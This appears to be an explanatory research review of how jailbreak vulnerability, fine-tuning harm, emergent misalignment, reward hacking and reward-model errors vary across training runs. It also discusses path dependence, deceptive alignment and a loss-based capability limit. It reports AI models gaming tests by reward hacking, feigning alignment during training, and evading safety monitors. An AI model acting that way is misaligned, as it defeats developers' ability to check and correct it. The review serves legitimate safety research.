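The automatic judge missed many refusals, and an audit against human labels lowered the estimated average vulnerability from 52.8% to 27.8%. However, the difference between copies and separate runs does not depend entirely on the judge. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. Their labels gave a difference of 0.156 before noise correction, compared with 0.203 from the judge on the same responses. With only 100 prompts, the 95% interval for the human figure is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

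It is less clear whether weak points become more predictable in larger models. For one data recipe, the correlation between separate runs was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. Three sizes with three pretraining runs each are too few to show a trend, and a billion parameters is small by current standards. All the models have similar architectures, and their safety training did not include reinforcement learning.

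### How often refusal fails

A correlation doesn't measure the overall level of vulnerability. If every prompt got past one model 10 percentage points more often than it got past another, the prompts' success rates on the two models would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore analyzed each model's average vulnerability separately and divided its variance across the 150 models into three parts.

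| Source of variance in average vulnerability | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12–70% |
| Pretraining run within a data recipe | 32% | 16–59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11–37% |

The data recipe strongly affects how often prompts succeed but has little effect on which ones do. The post-training seed also affects the average success rate more than the pattern across prompts. Changing the order of the safety examples makes a model somewhat more or less willing to refuse, but barely changes its relative weak points.

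A single model's average vulnerability typically differed from the mean for its data recipe by 3.44 percentage points. With an average of 52.8%, the relative variance R is about 0.004, which is small but thousands of times the relative variance of some language models' loss.

Vulnerabilities to different prompts tend to rise and fall together across runs. If they varied independently, the average over 3,212 prompts would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, even if each prompt's vulnerability were 0% or 100% at random in every run. The observed standard deviation is 3.44 points. A weak correlation between abilities would increase the variation in the loss in the same way.

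The spread is large enough to mislead researchers who compare pretraining data. The means of the 25 data recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the typical error from testing one model. When Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the rankings were the reverse of those from all six models per recipe. Testing three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the typical error to 1.99 points.

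### Harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning

Engineers often fine-tune a public model on harmless data to adapt it to a task, which can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the fine-tuning seed. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on each of two sets of ordinary instructions and answers, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the models 440 harmful requests and recorded the share that each model fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

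Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. The widest range was for the smaller model after four passes, where scores ran from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of this variation is noise from randomly sampling the responses. With 440 requests, the standard deviation from sampling is at most 2 percentage points per score, so five scores would typically span less than 5 points. The fine-tuning seed probably accounts for some of the 9-point range, though with many comparisons, the widest range is likely to be partly due to chance.

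The content of the data affected harmfulness much more than the seed did. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on its own answers to the same instructions, harmfulness rose far less than when they used the original human-written answers.

Readers of this literature can easily mistake sampling seeds for training seeds. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four finished models on 876 harmful prompts, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures (higher temperatures make sampling more random). A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the label changed at least once for 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even with greedy decoding, labels changed for 5–12% of prompts because of GPU nondeterminism and inconsistent judging. Larsen did not retrain any model, so these figures do not measure variation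 across training seeds.

Researchers sometimes resample a model's responses instead of retraining it, because retraining costs too much. *SHARD* (2026) does this for a safety training method and acknowledges that it is no substitute for training with several seeds. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies on a single trained model for most of its results, also because of cost.

A few training seeds can be enough when an effect is large. *DACE* (2026) compares two methods of safety training on a 7-billion-parameter model, with three seeds each. The main differences in safety were 10 to 100 times the standard deviation across seeds. Differences in how often the models answered harmless requests were small enough to be noise.

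Narrower tendencies can vary more between seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in models fine-tuned with three different seeds. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and much stronger with another. But the averages over the three seeds correlated strongly with the biases of the original fine-tuned model, so the pattern across biases repeated better than individual scores did.

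### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after narrow fine-tuning. In the original example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers have since produced the effect in many models and with many kinds of data, so its existence does not depend on a particular random seed. Researchers know much less about how its extent varies between runs of the same training recipe.

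Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviors had increased. However, they used only one fine-tuning seed for each combination of model and dataset, so a second run might have given a different mix of behaviors.

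Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned control models on harmless answers to the same prompts, with the same seed. Runs with different data can diverge even if they share a seed, so these controls don't rule out training randomness as a cause of the differences, although the paper argues that they do. Still, the near-perfect agreement between Chang and colleagues' post-trained copies suggests that fine-tuning one pretrained model twice may often give similar mixtures.

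Other studies used several seeds but did not isolate their effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports means over three seeds. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses five models with five seeds each and reports an average misalignment rate of 18.0% after fine-tuning of this kind, with a standard deviation of 19.0 points. That spread includes differences between models as well as between seeds, and the differences between models could account for most of it.

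*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers indirect evidence that runs can be alike. It varied the learning schedule and found that misalignment mostly followed the training loss, increasing as the loss fell. The largest score difference between runs shrank as the researchers evaluated more responses, so much of the apparent disagreement was probably sampling noise. Different seeds might behave the same way, but the experiment did not test them.

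### Reward hacking and the misalignment that follows

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that pass an automatic check, such as code that passes tests. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that ends the program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can also become misaligned in other situations.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems with faulty tests, repeating each condition four or five times. In some runs, the model never learned to hack, and its misalignment did not rise. In the others, it was exploiting the tests almost every time by the end, and its misalignment rose at about the same point in training as its hacking. Hacking therefore resembles the abilities that models acquire in only some runs.

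Runs that learned to hack also differed in how misaligned they became. Their scores, which average ten measures of misalignment, ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. In other runs, Jose and Stastny first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped this would stop the misalignment from spreading, but scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55. Every run with the documents scored higher than every run without them. If the documents had no effect, randomly dividing the nine runs would produce a separation this extreme about 0.8% of the time, so the direction of the effect was clear even though its size varied widely.

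Such comparisons need error bars that treat each run as one observation. For n runs with m test responses each, the variance of the average score is

σ²(run)/n + σ²(response)/(nm),

where σ²(run) is the variance between runs and σ²(response) is the variance between responses of one model. Collecting more responses reduces only the second term. Suppose five runs have an average misalignment rate of 30% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and researchers test 1,000 responses from each. The standard error of the average is about 2.3 points. If they instead pooled the 5,000 responses as though one model had written them all, they would calculate only 0.65 points. Jose and Stastny's main chart uses pooled responses, but they point out the problem and also report the results run by run.

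### When reward hacking begins

The onset of reward hacking also varies between runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts were hacks.

Deng and colleagues trained the larger model with ten seeds for each of eight recipes. They then repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 23.5%. It was 45% for a recipe that left the problems most open to hacking until last, and zero for a recipe with a low learning rate, possibly because those runs never reached the threshold. Deng and colleagues counted such runs as reaching it at the final step, so their onsets would all be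 the same.

Training can reinforce a hack only after the model happens to produce one, so the onset of hacking depends partly on chance. Once reinforced, the hack becomes more likely, including on other problems, and an early discovery can therefore bring the onset forward. Consistent with this, sampling more attempts per problem made hacking take over sooner. A model's initial rate of hacking did not reliably predict the onset, because some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the threshold.

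The distribution of onset times is more predictable than the onset time in any one run. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the model's probability of solving, hacking or failing each problem and updates it after each simulated batch. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model. For the larger model, its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error of estimates from five real runs. They also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems. In real runs, these delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders, so problem order had a large effect despite the variation between runs.

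A result can repeat across seeds and still fail to carry over to other training conditions. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three simulated environments where harmful or flattering advice could please some users, with three seeds for each combination of model and environment. When the model acted as a therapist, larger models learned less harmful behavior. The rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, and it remained clearly negative after accounting for variation between seeds. In the other two environments, larger models learned more harmful behavior, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72, a reversal that more seeds in any one environment would not have revealed.

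### Reward models with different pretraining seeds

The coding experiments used automatic tests as checks, but developers often use a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score a language model's answers. If reward models trained from different seeds make different mistakes, averaging their scores should make those mistakes harder to exploit.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model five times for each of three tasks, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Within each group of 25, accuracy on ordinary test data was similar, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

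The reward models disagreed more when they were used to select the best of many answers. This selection favors answers that the reward model used for it overrates. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate these answers too, while those with different pretraining seeds gave them significantly lower scores. On two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining seeds ranked different answers first out of 16 more than half the time. Using larger reward models did not remove the disagreement. The training recipe was underspecified because the preference data did not determine how the reward models would score unusual answers.

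Averaging five reward models worked better when the models had different pretraining seeds. In one test, Eisenstein and colleagues used the largest reward models to choose among 64 summaries. They measured how often a larger reward model, serving as judge, preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one.

| Reward used for the choice | Preferred to an ordinary summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
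| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Averaging an ensemble removes only the part of the error that its members do not share, and members from the same pretraining run share more of their error than members from different runs. Here, each new pretraining seed also came with a somewhat different sample of text, so the seed alone may not account for all the added diversity.

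Some errors were common to all the reward models, whatever their seeds, so averaging the models' scores did not prevent them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chat model to maximize the average score, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy.

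*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion using artificial preference labels from a larger reward model instead of people. The reward models in each ensemble differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of their data. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that models trained on real preference data can share more errors. Shared errors are bad for an ensemble, but they are also the easiest to predict, because another run of the same training recipe will probably repeat them.

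### The evidence by property

Studies that vary only the fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning seed do not show what a new pretraining run would produce, so the table lists them separately from studies that repeat pretraining. The table also includes hidden goals, which a model pursues without revealing them. None of these experiments measured whether such a goal would appear in one run and not another.

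| Property | New post-training seed, same pretrained model | New pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean refusal rate | Repeats approximately. The seed explains 19% of the variance between models (Chang and colleagues). | Repeats less closely. The pretraining run explains 32% of the variance. |
| Specific weak points | Repeat almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.984 (Chang and colleagues). | Repeat in part. The correlation is 0.811, but the best template stays the best in only 27% of pairs. |
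| Direction of a fine-tuning effect | Repeats. Harmfulness rose in every case that Fraser and colleagues tested. | Not measured |
| Size of a fine-tuning effect | Varies. Scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case (Fraser and colleagues). | Not measured |
| Onset of reward hacking | Varies. The median of five runs missed that of five others by 23.5% on average (Deng and colleagues), and some runs never learned to hack (Jose and Stastny). | Not measured |
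| Hidden goals | Not measured | Not measured |

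## What can be inferred about a model that is trained only once

Developers usually train each of their largest models only once, so they can't measure how much other runs would have differed. They can still repeat training at smaller sizes, save checkpoints of the large run and test the finished model. How much they can learn from each depends on whether small early differences between runs persist or fade as training continues.

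### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, a small change early in training can alter how the finished model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Training with low path dependence produces much the same model even when those details vary.

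The concept combines eight questions. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that the answers go together, but they have no proof, and each answer could turn out differently. The table pairs each question with a consequence for alignment.

| Question | Answer if path dependence is high | Consequence for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Do runs with different training seeds differ? | They do, in behavior and in circuits | A safe run is weak evidence about the next one |
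| Do small changes in the training setup matter? | They do | Other labs may have to copy a safe procedure exactly |
| Do runs fall into distinct clusters? | They do, instead of varying by degree | Some runs may have a safety property that others lack completely |
| Are the clusters stable? | A run enters one early and returns to it after a small disturbance | Weak corrections fade, but a strong enough one lasts |
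| Does a half-trained model predict the finished one? | It does | Developers can check a model's goals while it is still simple |
| Do early interventions have lasting effects? | They do | A few special training examples could shape the finished model |
| Do early circuits survive? | They do | A model that answers honestly early on may continue to do so as it becomes more capable |
| Can a fixed rule, such as a preference for small circuits, predict the outcome? | It cannot | Developers can't rely on such a rule to favor safe solutions |

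If path dependence is high, a developer could learn a lot about a large run from its own checkpoints but little from other runs. If it is low, other runs would be informative, but a check halfway through training might not be, because new circuits could replace the ones the developer had examined. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that general-purpose reasoning circuits form late and displace many earlier ones. They leave open whether consistency over time trades off against consistency between runs.

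### Two cases for deceptive alignment

Path dependence matters most for properties that ordinary tests can't detect, such as deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. During training it acts exactly like a model with the intended goal, so developers can't tell the two apart by their behavior.

Hubinger (2022) argues in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the solution a model learns depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to find one solution over another that fits the data equally well. For example, a classifier that has seen only blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another could learn to sort by color or by shape, but in Hubinger's example it always learns color.

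Hubinger compares three kinds of model, all of which fully understand what their developers want. The first has the developers' own values. The second works out the developers' wishes from what they tell it and follows them faithfully. The third, the deceptive model, follows the same wishes, but only to get through training.

If path dependence is high, a forecaster has to trace the steps by which training could reach each kind of model. This means estimating how many changes the model needs and how much each one improves its performance, because gradient descent favors large immediate gains. If path dependence is low, the steps don't matter, and training finds the simplest model that fits the data. Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. Hubinger considers low path dependence slightly more likely, but takes both cases seriously and expects a continuum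 between them.

If path dependence is low, either nearly all runs of a recipe would produce deceptive models or nearly none would, so agreement between runs would not be reassuring. If path dependence is high, a recipe could produce deceptive models in some fraction of its runs, and a developer who trains once has only one sample of the possible outcomes.

### Which claims later experiments bear on

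Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes the 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues and the erratic results of reinforcement learning. His evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network eventually finds an exact algorithm regardless of what it was doing before. These examples come from very different kinds of training. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post objected that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others not, so it makes little sense to ask whether we are in a world of high or low path dependence. Another commenter agreed and added that developers should treat path dependence as something they can influence by choosing the training process.

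Later experiments with repeated runs support this objection. In the PolyPythias models, each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers during training but no closer to those of runs with other pretraining seeds, as one would expect if training were highly path-dependent. But induction heads formed at nearly the same step in every run of a given configuration, and larger models' token predictions diverged early and then partly reconverged. The same training recipe can therefore be path-dependent in some respects and not in others.

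The reruns by Chang and colleagues are the clearest evidence of sensitivity to small changes, since rounding differences alone changed which jailbreaks worked. Zhao and colleagues found distinct clusters of successful and failed runs for several narrow abilities, but broad benchmark scores usually vary continuously between runs. The evidence that circuits survive is less direct. McCann's sparse autoencoder from an early Pythia checkpoint worked on the final model only after a rotation, which suggests that some of the early structure survived in different coordinates. None of these experiments pushed a half-trained model from one cluster toward another to test whether the clusters are stable.

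Hubinger's other evidence for low path dependence is compatible with differences between runs. For small networks, Mingard and colleagues compared the chance that gradient descent finds a particular solution with the chance of finding it by drawing random weights until a network fits the data. The two were similar, so the route taken by gradient descent seemed to matter little. But if 70% of the random networks that fit the data follow one rule and 30% follow another, and gradient descent has the same odds, about three runs in ten will follow the less common rule, even though the order of learning is irrelevant. The inductive bias would then be predictable, and a developer could forecast the odds but not the result of one run.

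Path dependence is also easier to demonstrate than to rule out. As the first commenter pointed out, one large difference between two runs shows that a process is path-dependent, whereas ruling out path dependence would require evidence that the models are equivalent on practically all inputs.

### Weights and gas molecules

Some researchers hope that large networks will follow simple laws despite these details. In a discussion on an AI safety forum, one participant compared the claim that humans can't secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers to the claim that they can't secure an engine containing 10²³ gas molecules. Engineers don't track the molecules, because temperature and pressure follow much simpler laws. The participant argued only that a large number of weights is not in itself a reason to think aligning a very capable AI is impossible, not that it would be easy.

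Self-averaging supports this narrow claim. An average over 10²³ independent molecules typically fluctuates by about three parts in a trillion, so adding molecules makes an engine more predictable. By the same arithmetic, an average over 175 billion independent weights would typically fluctuate by about two parts in a million.

Trained weights are not independent, however, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how predictable a model's loss or average vulnerability to jailbreaks is. If each of n independent terms varied by about as much as its mean, their average would have a relative variance R of about 1/n. The loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model described earlier had an R of at most about 0.000001, so it behaved like an average of a million or more such terms. Average vulnerability to jailbreaks had an R of about 0.004 in models with a billion parameters, equivalent to an average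 of only about 250 terms.

One forum commenter argued that a few weights, unlike a few molecules, can have a disproportionate influence. Researchers have found that removing a single "super weight" from some language models ruins the text they produce. This differs from a gas, but it doesn't show that training runs behave differently from one another, because every run might develop a few such weights and be fragile in the same way.

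The participants also disagreed about whether networks are chaotic. Some argued that small changes in the weights can greatly change behavior, at least in some conditions. Others answered that a network that sensitive would be hard to train. Repeated training runs suggest that both sides are partly right, because tiny numerical differences can change a model's weak points while leaving its loss nearly the same. But the effects of those differences grew over an entire training run, so they do not show that a finished model is equally sensitive to small changes in its weights.

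Another objection was that the behaviors people care about are not bulk properties. Engineers keep the conditions inside an engine within narrow limits, whereas people use language models in constantly changing situations, where the model's outputs often become new inputs. One participant thought the problem was more like forecasting the weather than calculating the heat that the Earth radiates. The existing theory of large networks also uses little information about what the data mean. In the solvable model of Bordelon and colleagues, the data enter mainly through each feature's variance and the target's weight on it. These quantities are enough to predict a loss, but not whether a language model will help someone make a weapon.

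Even bulk matter can behave unexpectedly. Chemists have made some crystals reliably for years and then lost the ability to make them, because a more stable form of the same substance appeared and tiny traces of it converted each new batch. The participant who had made the comparison replied that a larger amount of the substance would only have made the stable form appear sooner, so the number of molecules did not cause the problem. That seems right, but it does little to help someone predict when the new form will appear. Similarly, statistical laws can predict a model's training loss without identifying which rare event a particular run will contain.

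### Whether scale makes more properties repeat

For any fixed ability, training only once is usually less of a problem with larger models, because the share of runs that learn the ability tends to rise with size. But larger models also start to learn harder abilities, and whether a given run learns those may still depend on chance.

Making a network larger need not remove this uncertainty, as the earlier calculation with attention heads shows. If each of N heads has a small independent chance p of finding the pattern that an ability requires, a run's chance of learning the ability is between 5% and 95% when pN is between about 0.05 and 3. At any network size, a head is therefore about 58 times as likely to find the pattern for the easiest ability in this uncertain range as for the hardest. Making the network ten times as large shifts the range to abilities that are ten times harder to find,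 but doesn't narrow it. The number of uncertain abilities could rise or fall, depending on how many abilities there are of each difficulty, which nobody knows.

The evidence on other properties is mixed. Chang and colleagues found no clear trend in agreement on jailbreaks from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, and larger reward models still disagreed about unusual answers. In the question-forming task of Zhao and colleagues, six-layer models differed more from one another than three-layer models did. More encouragingly, larger PolyPythias models reconverged, but they were all trained on the same amount of text.

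Scale therefore makes familiar abilities more reliable, but it may not do the same for new ones. This is a problem for safety because developers most need to predict the abilities that first appear in their largest model, and smaller runs provide no direct examples of them.

### What a few runs can rule out

Statistics also limits what repeated training can establish. Suppose that a recipe produces a faulty model with probability p, independently in each run. The chance that n runs are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n sound runs leave open at 95% confidence:

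p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Sound runs, with no failures | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

PolyPythias has ten runs at each model size, and Zhao and colleagues used 80 for each mixture in their Qwen experiments. Even if all 80 runs were sound, the recipe could still fail about once in 27 attempts. A developer can be more confident than this if they have reasons independent of the runs to expect a low failure rate.

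Testing one model more thoroughly does not tighten the bound. A million prompts can give a precise estimate of how often that model misbehaves, but they cover only one training run. Repeating post-training on a single pretrained model takes less compute than repeating pretraining, but the resulting bound applies only to models that start from those pretrained weights.

A developer could train many small models instead, but would have to assume that failure rates don't change with size. All 40 runs at the four smaller PolyPythias sizes were stable, so if those sizes share one failure rate, it is below 7.2% at 95% confidence. At the next size, two of ten runs were unstable, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2.5% to 56%.

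The formula also assumes that tests always detect a fault. If a test catches only half of the faulty models, ten clean results don't rule out a failure rate as high as 52%. If it catches none, no number of runs is enough. Deceptive alignment poses this problem, because a developer who can't recognize a deceptive model will not learn how often a recipe produces one by repeating the training run.

If tests can detect a fault, the developer of a finished model mostly needs to know whether that model has it, and can examine the model directly. How often the training recipe produces the fault matters more before training, when a developer decides whether to start a run, and whenever a new run replaces the tested model.

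### A capability limit based on an average

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss whether they could agree in advance on limits for models they had not yet trained. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing such limits partly on perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques behind modern AI mostly harness intelligence from one simpler process, training a network to predict or compress an enormous body of data, so progress in that process should be a good guide to progress in AI.

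Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would be based on several measurements, including perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. A loss of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.0, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

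OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

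Loss is repeatable across runs, which supports the proposal. In the smaller models described earlier, changing the pretraining seed typically changed the loss by a few thousandths to about a hundredth. If the same is true of OpenAI's largest models on this test, a seed difference of 0.003 amounts to about a week of progress at the recent rate. Loss is also easier to predict than most measures of a model's abilities or refusals. Developers can forecast it with a scaling law, so they could often tell before a run whether it would cross the limit.

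Loss also tracks at least one property that matters for oversight. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. A limit on how low loss goes could therefore slow the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring, a safety method that developers currently rely on.

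But knowing a model's loss does not reveal which abilities the model has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. An average can also conceal individual errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result that, under its assumptions, if a model predicts one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity.

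Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool", partly because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. Kaplan mainly objected that a limit on pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

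*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a pretraining loss of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 despite a lower loss of 0.876. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Because OpenAI trained these models differently after pretraining, the figures are not evidence about seeds. They do show that developers can deliberately produce large differences in ability at the same loss, beyond the smaller ones that arise by chance.

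Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that the scores of public reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity rose about half as fast as those of the best public models. If this applies to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a limit led companies to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

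Measuring loss consistently across companies is easier. Each company uses its own code as test data, so their current figures are not comparable. Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. A passage with a total loss of 100 nats averages 1.00 nats per token over 100 tokens but 0.80 over 125. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference if everyone used the same text. A company could still cheat by making its model worse on the test text alone, although Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game.

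Kaplan supports coordination between labs but wants more than one measurement. The proposed alternatives are a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results. Capability scores and monitoring tests measure what a particular run has learned, including abilities that another pretraining seed might not have produced. Developers can forecast the loss before training begins, but they can apply these tests only once there is a model. A limit on loss could therefore help them decide whether to start a run, and the tests whether to continue it or use the resulting model.
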